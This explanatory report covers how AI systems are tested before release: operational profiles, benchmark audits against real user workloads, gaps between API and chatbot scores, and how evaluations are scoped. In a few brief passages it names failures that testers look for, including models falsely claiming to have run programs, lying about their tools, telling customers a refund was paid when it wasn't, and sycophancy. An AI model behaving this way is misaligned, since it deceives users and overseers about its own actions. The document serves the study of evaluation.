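# Testing AI systems on real user workloads before release

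## What does it mean for a test to cover real use?

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI system before its developer releases it. To test a chatbot or coding assistant built on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it), someone usually gives a set of inputs to the candidate model, which the developer is considering for release, and collects the replies. A person or another model then labels each reply as a failure or not. Depending on what the testers care about, a failure may be a wrong answer, an invented source, help with a crime, or a false claim to have run a program. Developers run most of these tests, and outside evaluators run some.

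A system's workload is the mix of requests, contexts and tools it meets in use, with the share of each. After release, the inputs come from users, who may paste in half a contract or change their minds in the fourth message. Most tests are constructed tests, which use inputs that somebody wrote, generated or selected for the purpose. They include public benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks for comparing systems, and tests that use prompts devised to provoke bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's research post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), evaluations across the industry generally mix synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and prompts from real traffic that testers picked for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Tests that use these real prompts are still constructed, because testers selected the prompts for those qualities.

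### Two jobs for a test

People test a system to estimate how often it will fail in use and to find out what can go wrong when someone tries to make it fail. Software engineers separated these two goals long before language models. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, distinguished checking that a finished program works well enough to pass on from looking for inputs that make it fail so that programmers can fix it. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, called the first operational testing and the second debug testing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the same distinction to language models and compares it to learning to drive, where an instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner wants to see something like an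 ordinary drive.

The two jobs call for different inputs. An operational tester selects each input with the probability it has in use, so the share of tests that fail estimates the failure rate users will meet. A debug tester selects inputs that look likely to fail, with little regard for how common they are. As Frankl and colleagues point out, the share of failures in debug testing has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use. A model that fails on 40% of a set of malicious prompts may fail one ordinary user in a thousand, or one in ten.

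Debug testing can still be the better way to improve a system, and Frankl and colleagues worked out when. Suppose that a program fails on a single group of inputs, which makes up a share q of use, that each debug test hits this group with probability d, and that whoever hits it repairs it completely. After T tests, the expected remaining failure rate is q(1 − d)^T with debug testing and q(1 − q)^T with operational testing, so debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. As an invented example, if one request in 10,000 triggers the failure, 1,000 ordinary requests have a little under a 10% chance of including one that does. A debug tester who hits the group once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly find it in the same number of tests. But d depends on the tester's hunches, and it is zero if the tester looks in the wrong place.

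When failing inputs fall into many groups, a debug tester may also find many failures that hardly matter. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A long list of repaired problems is therefore weak evidence that users will see fewer failures.

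Frankl and colleagues found that neither of the two methods is better in general. They modelled repairs as introducing no new failures, which is optimistic for language models because further training to correct one behaviour can disrupt others.

### The operational profile

An operational tester needs a description of use to sample from. The classic form is the operational profile, a list of the ways a system is used with the probability of each. The idea goes back to a 1987 book by John Musa, Anthony Iannino and Kazuhira Okumoto. Musa (1996) recalled in *The Operational Profile* that its purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible. Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out a systematic way to draw up a profile in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). His case for using one was partly economic. If schedules slip and managers cut testing short,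 testers who have followed the profile will already have given the most testing to the operations customers use most.

Musa's standard example was a telephone service, adapted from a real AT&T project, that forwards a subscriber's calls to whatever number the subscriber has entered. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article for the site StickyMinds, he divided 500 test cases among the service's operations in proportion to their use. Forwarding a fax made up 17% of use, so it received 85 test cases. Within an operation, the tester chose among the possible variants with equal probability. Musa also let testers adjust the frequencies for critical operations, so share of use was not the only factor.

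Given a profile and a failure rate for each kind of use, the failure rate that users should expect is a weighted average:

**expected failure rate = sum over kinds of use of (share of use × failure rate)**

Frankl and colleagues write the same sum over single inputs. Each input either fails or doesn't, so the failure rate is the total probability of the failing inputs. If that total is θ and successive requests are independent, the chance of N requests without a failure is (1 − θ)^N.

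### Coverage and representativeness

An invented example shows what the formula does. An assistant has three kinds of use, with these shares and failure rates:

| Kind of use | Share of use | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Coding | 25% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Medical questions | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| All use | 100% | | 2.7% |

The expected failure rate is 2.7%. Medical questions are one request in twenty and produce more than a third of the failures.

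Suppose a tester gives the three kinds equal weight. The average of 1%, 4% and 20% is 8.3%, about three times the true figure. A second tester leaves out medicine, weights summarising and coding equally, and gets 2.5%. This is close to the true figure only by accident, because the test has far too much coding in it, which makes up for the missing medicine. The second tester could publish a nearly correct failure rate and know nothing about the medical failures, which are 37% of all the failures that users will meet (1.0 of every 2.7).

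Coverage is how fully a test set includes the kinds of request that occur in real use. Representativeness is how closely the proportions of those kinds match their proportions in real use. The first test has good coverage but poor representativeness. The second is poor on both, and readers can't tell this from its headline number.

Poor representativeness is much easier to repair than missing coverage. The first tester knows the failure rate for each kind of request, so anyone who also knows each kind's share of real use can multiply each rate by its share and add the results to get 2.7%. But if a test contains no medical questions, their failure rate can't be calculated from its results. Zhao describes the general method for repairing representativeness, which statisticians call importance sampling. Testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then reweight the results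 to match the operational profile.

In theory, one set of tests can therefore both estimate the overall failure rate and supply enough failures to study. For example, with 900 tests of the invented assistant, dividing them in proportion to use gives 45 medical questions, of which about 9 fail. Dividing them equally among the kinds of use gives 300 medical questions, of which about 60 fail, so the people who must fix the problem have many more failures to examine. After the results are reweighted by each kind's share of use, the equal division also estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as the proportional one, with a standard error of half a percentage point in either case. This works only if the tester knows those shares and the medical questions in the test resemble the ones people ask.

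### Whose use, and how finely divided?

Musa thought that finding the shares was usually not hard for ordinary software. In the StickyMinds article, he wrote that the business side of a company often has the data, or a previous release can supply it, and that even a profile with errors is far better than none. Frankl and colleagues were less optimistic. They wrote that a profile over individual inputs is too detailed to obtain in many applications, and that even a crude approximation takes considerable effort. Errors in the profile still matter. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Laboratories report on a large industrial system whose testers used an operational profile, found that the reliability measured in a beta test differed from what was expected, and attributed the gap to differences in operational profile.

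Language models make real use harder to cover, first because people use the same model for such different things. If a clinic adopts the invented assistant and its staff use it 30% for summarising, 20% for coding and 50% for medical questions, their expected failure rate is 11.1%, even though the model hasn't changed. The chance of ten requests in a row without a failure is 76% for an average user and 31% for a member of the clinic's staff. The equal-weight test, which overstated the failure rate threefold for the general public, understates it for the clinic. Zhao calls reliability user-specific in this sense, which implies that a test can be representative only of a stated group's use.

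In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a statistical model in which reliability depends on how a system is used. They divide use into domains such as law and coding, divide those further (coding into Python and C++, for example), and assign each domain and subdivision a share of use. A vendor can then estimate reliability for the whole system, and a Python programmer can estimate it for Python alone. Zhao reports that in their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another, and that changing only the mix of the two, which was assumed rather than measured, substantially changed the inferred reliability.

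Deciding how finely to divide use is harder than it looks. Musa could choose among the variants of a fax call with equal probability because the system processed them in much the same way. Language models can't be relied on to do this. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which one model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The model was small (LLaMA-2-13B), each prompt included a few worked examples, and the result doesn't show how often real users hit the bad formats. Still, "medical questions, 20%" may combine phrasings that almost always work with phrasings that almost never do. Coverage always depends on how use is divided, so a test that covers medicine as one of three kinds of use may miss many of the medical kinds on a list of three hundred.

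Real use also includes the order of turns in a conversation. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) describes an older way to capture order, in which testers model use as a set of states with a probability for each step from one to the next, then sample whole sequences. For a chatbot, the states would have to include most of what people talk about, so it is easier to start from records of what users did. In deployment simulation, a developer does this by giving recorded conversations to a candidate model and measuring its new replies.

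The formula gives every failure equal weight, so a clumsy summary counts as much as advice to take a dangerous dose. Frankl and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested applying their analysis separately to each level of severity. The formula also assumes that the tester will recognise a failure. OpenAI uses the word "coverage" for this second problem, the difficulty of being confident that a set of prompts will bring out every type of undesired behaviour. A test set could match the workload perfectly and still give a false picture if nobody checked whether, say, the model was lying about its tools.

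### Tests from use or tests for the purpose

Engineers have disagreed before about which of the two kinds of testing to use. Frankl and colleagues describe Cleanroom, a software development method whose developers generally did no debug testing and relied on formal methods followed by random tests in proportion to use. The idea of giving up debug testing profoundly disturbed experienced developers of systems such as flight-control software, and the testing specialist Boris Beizer warned that Cleanroom led to false confidence.

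Developers of AI systems now face the same dispute. Tests drawn from real use can estimate how often a system fails, while purpose-built tests can find failures that a sample of ordinary requests would miss because they are rare or deliberately provoked. OpenAI calls deployment simulation a complement to adversarial testing, not a replacement for it, but that leaves open how much of each to do before a release.

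## Do benchmarks reflect what users do and predict how well a system serves them?

Benchmarks are the constructed tests that outsiders see most, because developers publish the scores when they release a model. A buyer who reads that one model scored 92% and another 87% will probably expect the higher scorer to serve them better. The buyer is assuming that the benchmark's questions resemble what users ask and that the model with the better score does better in use. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, an eye chart doesn't resemble a road sign, but a person's score on the chart predicts whether they can read the sign.

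### What people use chatbots for

Checking whether a benchmark reflects what users do requires a record of use to compare it with. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations with OpenAI's chatbot by topic. The sample contained more than 1.5 million messages sent by 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and a relatively small share were about computer programming. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the same research, reports that tutoring alone made up roughly 10% of messages and that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%.

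People use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, differently from ChatGPT. Anthropic (2026) analysed conversations from November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, and found more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude's website. The ten most common accounted for 24% of the sampled conversations, and the most common tasks were mostly coding. OpenAI and Anthropic classify conversations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but a set of programming problems is clearly closer to Claude's workload than to ChatGPT's. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled often enough to show usage by the hour and began to label what each conversation produced. Developers can therefore draw up something close to an operational profile for their own products.

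Anthropic's figures also show how hard it is for a benchmark to cover individual tasks. If ten tasks make up 24% of conversations, about 3,000 others share the remaining 76%, an average of 0.025% each, or one conversation in 4,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include fewer than a quarter of these tasks. Since no benchmark of ordinary size could cover them all, it is more useful to know whether benchmarks repeatedly leave out the same kinds of request.

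### Comparing benchmark questions with users' questions

The most direct comparison of benchmark questions with users' questions is limited to a narrow field, climate change. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of graduate-level climate science questions that language models generated from textbooks. About 3,000 of the user questions came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations with language models, and the rest came from ClimateQ&A, a specialised system that members of the French public used.

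A language model then labelled each question by its topic, what the person wanted, and the form of answer they would expect. A question could have up to three labels of each type, weighted by relevance. If it had two topics, for instance, the main topic got two-thirds of the weight and the other got one-third. The researchers added up these weights to get a profile of each collection, showing each label's share. They compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the profiles have no labels in common.

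The three collections of user questions covered very similar topics, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, even though they came from different services. The topics in the ClimaQA benchmark were quite different. Its share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher than among users, and it had almost no questions about climate policy and the energy transition, which users asked about a good deal. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. Most benchmark questions called for a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options, while users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists. These differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the difference in topics doesn't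 fully explain them.

ClimaQA is therefore poor on both representativeness and coverage, and reweighting can't make up for the near absence of questions about climate policy. The audit has limits. It examined only one family of benchmarks, half of its user questions came from a site that people visit to ask about the climate, and it kept only the first message of each conversation from the two general collections. A language model did the labelling, though labelling errors are unlikely to explain a 63-point difference.

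Part of the reason for the mismatch is practical. Liu and colleagues point out that users' questions are open-ended and depend on context, so it is hard to get reference answers for them in large numbers. A multiple-choice question about the atmosphere is far easier to mark than advice on insulating a house. The researchers suggest starting from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose topics closely match those that users ask about.

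*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) covers far more benchmarks in less detail. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. A small language model labels each item by subject and required skill. Among the English items, 65.1% fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, has questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. Some of these mismatches must be labelling errors, since the model identified the subject correctly only 87.1% of the time on a validation set. Even so, anyone who judges a benchmark's coverage by its name will miss much of what it contains, including questions that could fill gaps elsewhere.

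BenchHub also compared three collections that people use to summarise a model's general ability. Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous replies, is the closest of the three to recorded use. Humanities and social science made up 25.5% of its questions, but more than half of both MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MixEval, a mixture of benchmark questions that its designers chose to match what real users ask. Chatbot Arena's visitors may not be typical users, but benchmark designers who aim at real use evidently disagree about what it looks like.

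### Gaps within a single skill

Benchmarks need to match more than users' broad subjects, because coverage within a subject can be very uneven. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding benchmark items that test a particular use. The user describes that use in ordinary words, a language model writes sample test questions for it, and the tool retrieves the most similar of about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. When the description was writing a function in Python, another language model judged 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 34.6% for JavaScript and 10.0% for the Go language. The spread was smaller in creative writing, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction.

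These percentages describe what the search returned, not everything in the benchmarks, and the ten practitioners who checked a sample often disagreed about what was relevant. Even so, the differences between programming languages are too large to ignore. A company that writes its software in Go learns little from a high "coding" score if nearly all the problems are in Python. But the tool doesn't measure how many people program in Go. If very few did, a benchmark with only a handful of Go problems would reflect general use but still have too few for that company.

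Someone still has to think of asking about Go. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to find gaps without any such list. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. An automatic process gives each feature a description in words, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements", and the researchers treat it as a concept. As a model reads a benchmark's questions, they record how strongly each concept is active per token (a word or piece of a word), and calculate:

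**coverage of a concept = its activation on the benchmark ÷ the average activation of all concepts on that benchmark**

A value of 1 means average coverage. The researchers applied this to ten benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Most concepts had low coverage, but a few, such as discussions of English Premier League football, had very high coverage. About 1% were missing, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information". Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role play was also among the least covered. Both behaviors are part of conversation, and a model rarely needs either in a test with one question and one correct answer.

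The scores barely changed across 100 repeats of the analysis, each leaving out a random fifth of the questions. But the method compares benchmarks with the concepts inside a small model, and nobody knows how often users need those concepts. Many may hardly matter for a given test. A language model that checked the list rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. The method also can't find a gap for any concept that the small model lacks. It is better for suggesting gaps to look for than for measuring how far a benchmark departs from real use.

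Specialist research can supply a different standard for judging benchmarks. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) analysed 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks that involve people's own health data, such as readings from glucose monitors and fitness trackers. Research on self-tracking divides it into deciding what to record, recording it, bringing the data together, reflecting on them, and acting on the result. The benchmarks concentrated on analysing data already collected, and they give little information to someone who wants help deciding what to record. Like the concept analysis, this audit did not use chat logs, so it can identify a missing activity but not how many users are affected.

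### The same questions through a different door

Even a benchmark with the right questions could mislead, because testers and users usually access the model differently. Testers send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Most people type into a chatbot, where the company adds hidden instructions and may change other things. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the effect of these differences by asking identical questions through both interfaces.

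They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. Six of the benchmarks cover general abilities, and the researchers used a condensed set of 858 items from these six. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge, and sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever tells the story in a personal dispute. The researchers asked every question five times by each route, sending the paired requests within seconds of each other. They used new accounts with memory switched off and opened a fresh chat for every question. They also turned off web search where they could, and told Gemini not to search because they couldn't turn it off there.

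Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbot. All seven systems were less accurate in the chatbot, by amounts ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The chatbots were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. Some differences on individual tests were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the sycophancy test as a chatbot, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

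A uniform loss wouldn't matter to someone choosing between systems, since it would leave their order unchanged. But the losses differed, and in some cases the order did change:

| Benchmark | System | Score through API | Score through chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
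| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |

Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much the systems' order changed. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, but it depended heavily on how far apart the systems' scores were. On AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, scores ranged from about 12% to 63% and the correlation was 0.96. On MMLU, all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96% and the correlation was 0.11. When scores are that close, different results on a few questions can change the whole ranking, and some of that change would happen even if the researchers used the same route twice.

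The researchers mostly failed to explain the loss of accuracy. Adding approximate copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' answers, but it barely changed the accuracy gap. For the five systems whose instructions had become public, the average size of the gap, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect. The researchers couldn't confirm that a company runs exactly the same model behind both the API and the chatbot, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. The cause matters little to a buyer, because the published score still wasn't measured on the product. A developer testing its own candidate model can avoid the problem more easily, by running the benchmark through the complete product.

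The comparison covers only one difference between a test and real use. The questions were still benchmark questions, and Wang and colleagues note that long, natural conversations could widen or narrow the gap.

### When a poor match changes the ranking

A benchmark can have the wrong mix of questions and still put models in the right order. Let w be the share of use that belongs to each kind of request, and let a and b be the failure rates of models A and B on that kind. Model A serves users better overall whenever

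**the sum over kinds of use of w × (b − a) is greater than zero**

If A fails less often on every kind of request, the sum is positive for any mix, and an unrepresentative benchmark gives the right answer anyway. The order can change only if each model is better at something. The invented assistant that summarises, codes and answers medical questions can serve as model A, with a rival that is worse at summarising and better at the rest:

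| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1% | 3% |
| Coding | 4% | 3% |
| Medical questions | 20% | 10% |
| Benchmark with equal weights | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| General public (70%, 25%, 5%) | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Clinic (30%, 20%, 50%) | 11.1% | 6.5% |

Model B scores better than model A on the benchmark, but it is the right choice only for the clinic, not for the general public. If model B also failed less often than model A at summarising, it would have the better score on all three mixes.

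*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports how often real models trade strengths in this way. Among 15 open models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in a different order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. Pairs with similar total scores often had different strengths. Among English pairs within 5 points of each other overall, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical pair differed by 4.70 points on an average subject.

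BenchHub then drew repeated sets of 1,000 questions in four different mixes, including those of Chatbot Arena and MixEval. A model's accuracy on English questions varied by 3.39 points on average from one mix to another. A model's distribution of ranks differed significantly in more than half of the comparisons between two mixes, but with 100 simulated tests for each mix, a statistical test can detect a shift too small to matter to any buyer. The reported practical effects are modest. When BenchHub assembled questions for an English legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two stayed the same and lower ranks changed.

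Diddee and colleagues found bigger changes. They took uses that already have a specialised benchmark, retrieved related questions from other benchmarks, and ranked eight models on both. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Because small samples produce unstable rankings, they also compared the specialised benchmark with random subsets of itself and counted only the disagreement beyond that. For some uses the retrieved questions preserved the ranking, and for others they reversed parts of it. For example, the best models on a multiple-choice test of Hindu mythology came nearly last on retrieved items about Hinduism.

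Those retrieved items, however, came from HellaSwag, where a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. One of them was the start of a how-to article on learning about ancient Hinduism, which matched the subject but not the task. The same thing happened with "solving puzzles", where one benchmark had the model count coloured objects and another included a plea for help with a first crossword. An audit that compares only subjects would count both as matches, so whether two tests cover the same topics is weak evidence of whether they will rank models alike.

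There is some evidence that benchmark rankings match people's preferences. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which results on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short conversations where a language model grades the replies, correlated well with human preferences. Together with the AA-Omniscience result, this suggests that a large lead on a well-chosen benchmark usually indicates better performance in use. A one-point lead near the top of a leaderboard may disappear if only the interface changes. Preferences also measure only part of how well a system serves people, since a person can prefer a confident reply that turns out to be wrong.

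### Do better scores make a system more useful?

A system with a high benchmark score may still fail to help users, even when the benchmark's questions are well chosen, because the score rates the model's answers and people care about what happens after they get them. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) argue that this failure is systematic. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law and identified three recurring causes. Testers substitute something easy to measure for what they care about, such as fluency for correctness. They measure how people perform with the AI's help but neglect what people can do later without it. They also publish averages that hide failures among particular groups.

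Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility instead, which they define as a change in what a person is able to do:

**utility = capability after using the system − capability before using it**

Capability here is a list of measures, such as the quality of decisions, how much a person remembers, and how safely they work, with a separate list for each group of users, goal and setting. In an invented example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that it passes 89% of benchmark problems and speeds up tasks by 32%. The company can't tell from those figures whether junior engineers will learn less or whether security engineers will have more faults to find.

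The three causes are real, and the hidden average is the same problem as in the clinic example. The evidence that benchmarks generally mislead is much weaker. Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered cases of failure, but calculating how often a good score misleads also requires knowing how many systems scored well and then worked well. Several of the cases have little to do with benchmarks for generative AI, including COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and SafeRent, which rates prospective tenants. The Epic Sepsis model did well in its developer's internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases in use. That is a strong reason to test a medical system in the hospital that will use it, but it doesn't show whether public leaderboards rank chatbots correctly.

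Mondal and Bhardwaj's definition of utility also has to be applied with care. A junior engineer will usually learn a lot in a year even without an AI assistant, so comparing her ability at the end with her ability at the start would credit the assistant with what she learned from ordinary experience. Mondal and Bhardwaj also allow a comparison with what the person could do unaided at the same time. For lasting effects, the cleanest design would assign some engineers to work without the assistant and later compare them with those who had it.

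Studies involving people have tested more directly whether good answers lead to good outcomes. In a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, members of the public who used language models to make decisions about medical problems did worse than the same models given the cases directly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that software maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests. Benchmark scores don't reflect that a patient may leave out a symptom or misread the advice, or that a program that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain. These results count against reading a score as a success rate more than against using it to rank models, because a system can do much worse in use than on a benchmark and still be the best one available.

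User satisfaction is easier to measure than capability, but it is hard to interpret. In late 2025, Awan and colleagues surveyed 388 people, mostly through technology forums, and based their comparisons of products on a second wave of 237. The average satisfaction ratings of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable, despite what the researchers describe as vast differences in benchmark performance. This doesn't establish that benchmarks miss what users care about, because people rated products they had chosen to use. More than 80% used at least two, and someone disappointed with a product may have stopped using it before the survey. Only about 40 to 45 people rated Claude or DeepSeek in detail, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Respondents' reasons for choosing a product also included its interface and friends' recommendations, which no test of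 answers would capture.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks give every model the same questions and marking. This makes them unlike real use, but it also makes a difference in score easier to attribute to the models. Recorded traffic is harder to use for comparison because the questions change from month to month and each company sees only its own users. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, who are critical of health benchmarks, value them for their consistent procedures and for covering more tasks and settings than small studies with users. They add that language models change quickly and need continual retesting, which is much easier with a benchmark than with a new group of volunteers each time. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* likewise calls total scores vital for following progress at a high level.

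Not every benchmark was designed to represent what users do. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems because its designers wanted to test mathematical reasoning. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how useful such questions can be. They deliberately included easy benchmarks because models score near the top on them through the API, so any loss in the chatbot is easy to see. Ordinary conversations would have given them no agreed answers to mark against, and a difference of 3.4 points would have been much harder to detect.

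A developer deciding whether to release a model can use benchmarks to check quickly whether it has become better or worse at particular skills. Benchmarks can't measure how often the model will fail for its users, because that depends on a mix of requests that most benchmarks don't contain and on a product that most testers don't use. Measuring how people's abilities change would come closer to what matters, but it takes so long that most results would arrive too late to inform the release.

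## How are evaluations scoped and ordered before a release?

Nobody can test a candidate model on everything that users might do with it. Before testing starts, the developer has to set the scope of the evaluation by deciding which uses and failures to examine and what results would stop the release. The developer also has to order the tests, because a trial with real users costs more and exposes more people to failures than a script that runs overnight.

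### Setting the scope

Testers start scoping an evaluation by identifying what the system is, who will use it and for what tasks. At the hypothetical clinic, staff use an assistant for summarising, coding and medical questions. If the assistant can read patient records, testers have to check whether it puts one patient's details into another's summary. If only staff use it, many questions will be in clinical shorthand, so a test set written in the words of worried patients would be a poor match.

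The next step is to list foreseeable misuse, which the European Union's AI Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Much of it isn't malicious. For example, a receptionist might forward an answer meant for a doctor straight to a patient. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a post by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends going through the system's features and asking how each could fail, which safeguard deals with the failure, what happens if that safeguard fails too, and how much harm would follow.

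Testers then choose what to measure. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. The description has to name something testers can count, such as "the share of dosage questions that get a wrong dose" rather than "medical safety."

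Each measure needs a threshold, the result that would make the developer act. Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set one when no standard exists. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and require a fix and a new test whenever one appears. For everything else, they can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar products. Comparison with the previous version is convenient, but the new version can pass with the same weaknesses as the old one.

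The threshold also determines how many tests the developer has to run. Suppose the clinic wants 95% confidence that the assistant gives a wrong dose in fewer than one answer in 100. By the formula for a run of requests without a failure, (1 − θ)^N, the assistant must answer 299 representative dosage questions without a wrong dose. For fewer than one in 1,000, it must answer 2,995. No number of tests can establish that an unacceptable failure never happens, so a rule of "no failures" means little unless the developer also states how many tests it ran.

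Finally, the developer decides what to leave out and records each omission and the reason for it. The clinic might skip questions in Polish because none of its staff write in it. If it later hires someone who does, a manager can see from the record that nobody tested this use. Without the record, the manager could easily assume that a good overall result covered Polish too.

### Testing a model and testing a product

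The scope has to specify whether testers will examine the model or the whole product. Singapore AISI describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. The product may search a company's documents before the model answers, filter the model's inputs and outputs, remember earlier conversations, and let the model use tools.

The same weakness can have different consequences in different products. A model that invents facts may make up a historical event. In a customer-service chatbot, it may make up a refund policy. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it may pay out the wrong amount or tell the customer that it has paid when it hasn't. A test of the model's knowledge of history would reveal little about the refund failures.

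Evaluators should test a product through the same access its users have, reproduce its tools, filters and memory, and isolate the test from live systems. Singapore AISI gives an API as an example of realistic access. That is right for customers who build on the API but not for people who type into a chatbot, because Wang and colleagues measured losses of accuracy between the two routes.

The institute advises evaluators to map out the categories of use and then choose a suitable number of test questions from each. This gives good coverage, but the results still need reweighting by each category's share of use. It also advises checking artificial questions against experts' judgement and real user logs, because realistic test data are harder to create than they seem.

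Testing the whole product makes results harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, points out that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. If a chatbot reveals private data, the fault could be in the model, the search component or the filter. Developers therefore need to test both the whole product, which can show that users will meet a failure, and its components, which can show where to fix it.

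### From a script to real users

Developers usually start with tests that are easy to repeat and put nobody at risk, then move towards conditions closer to real use. They rarely get through this sequence without repeating tests. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the developer decides whether to release the model. A developer that retrains a model to fix a problem has to repeat the earlier tests, because their results came from a version it no longer plans to release.

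Automated tests of the model come first. A developer can run thousands of prompts on a model overnight and repeat them exactly on the next version, which shows whether a skill has improved or a known failure has returned. Most of the work is writing the prompts and deciding how to mark the answers. According to Smith, NIST's draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as best for structured tasks with stable answers that testers can verify. They work less well when the task is subjective or involves people.

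Tests of the full system also catch failures that arise between the parts. For example, a filter may block a correct answer from the model, or the search component may supply last year's refund policy. These tests require testers to build and maintain a realistic copy of the product, with stand-ins for outside services so that a test refund doesn't pay a real customer.

Red teamers can read a reply and change their approach, which a fixed script can't do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says they mainly aim for a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". They organise the search with lists of risks and types of attack, but they can also find behaviour that nobody had thought to list. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes a NIST official as saying that such discoveries can inform later evaluations. Red teaming mainly requires skilled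 people's time.

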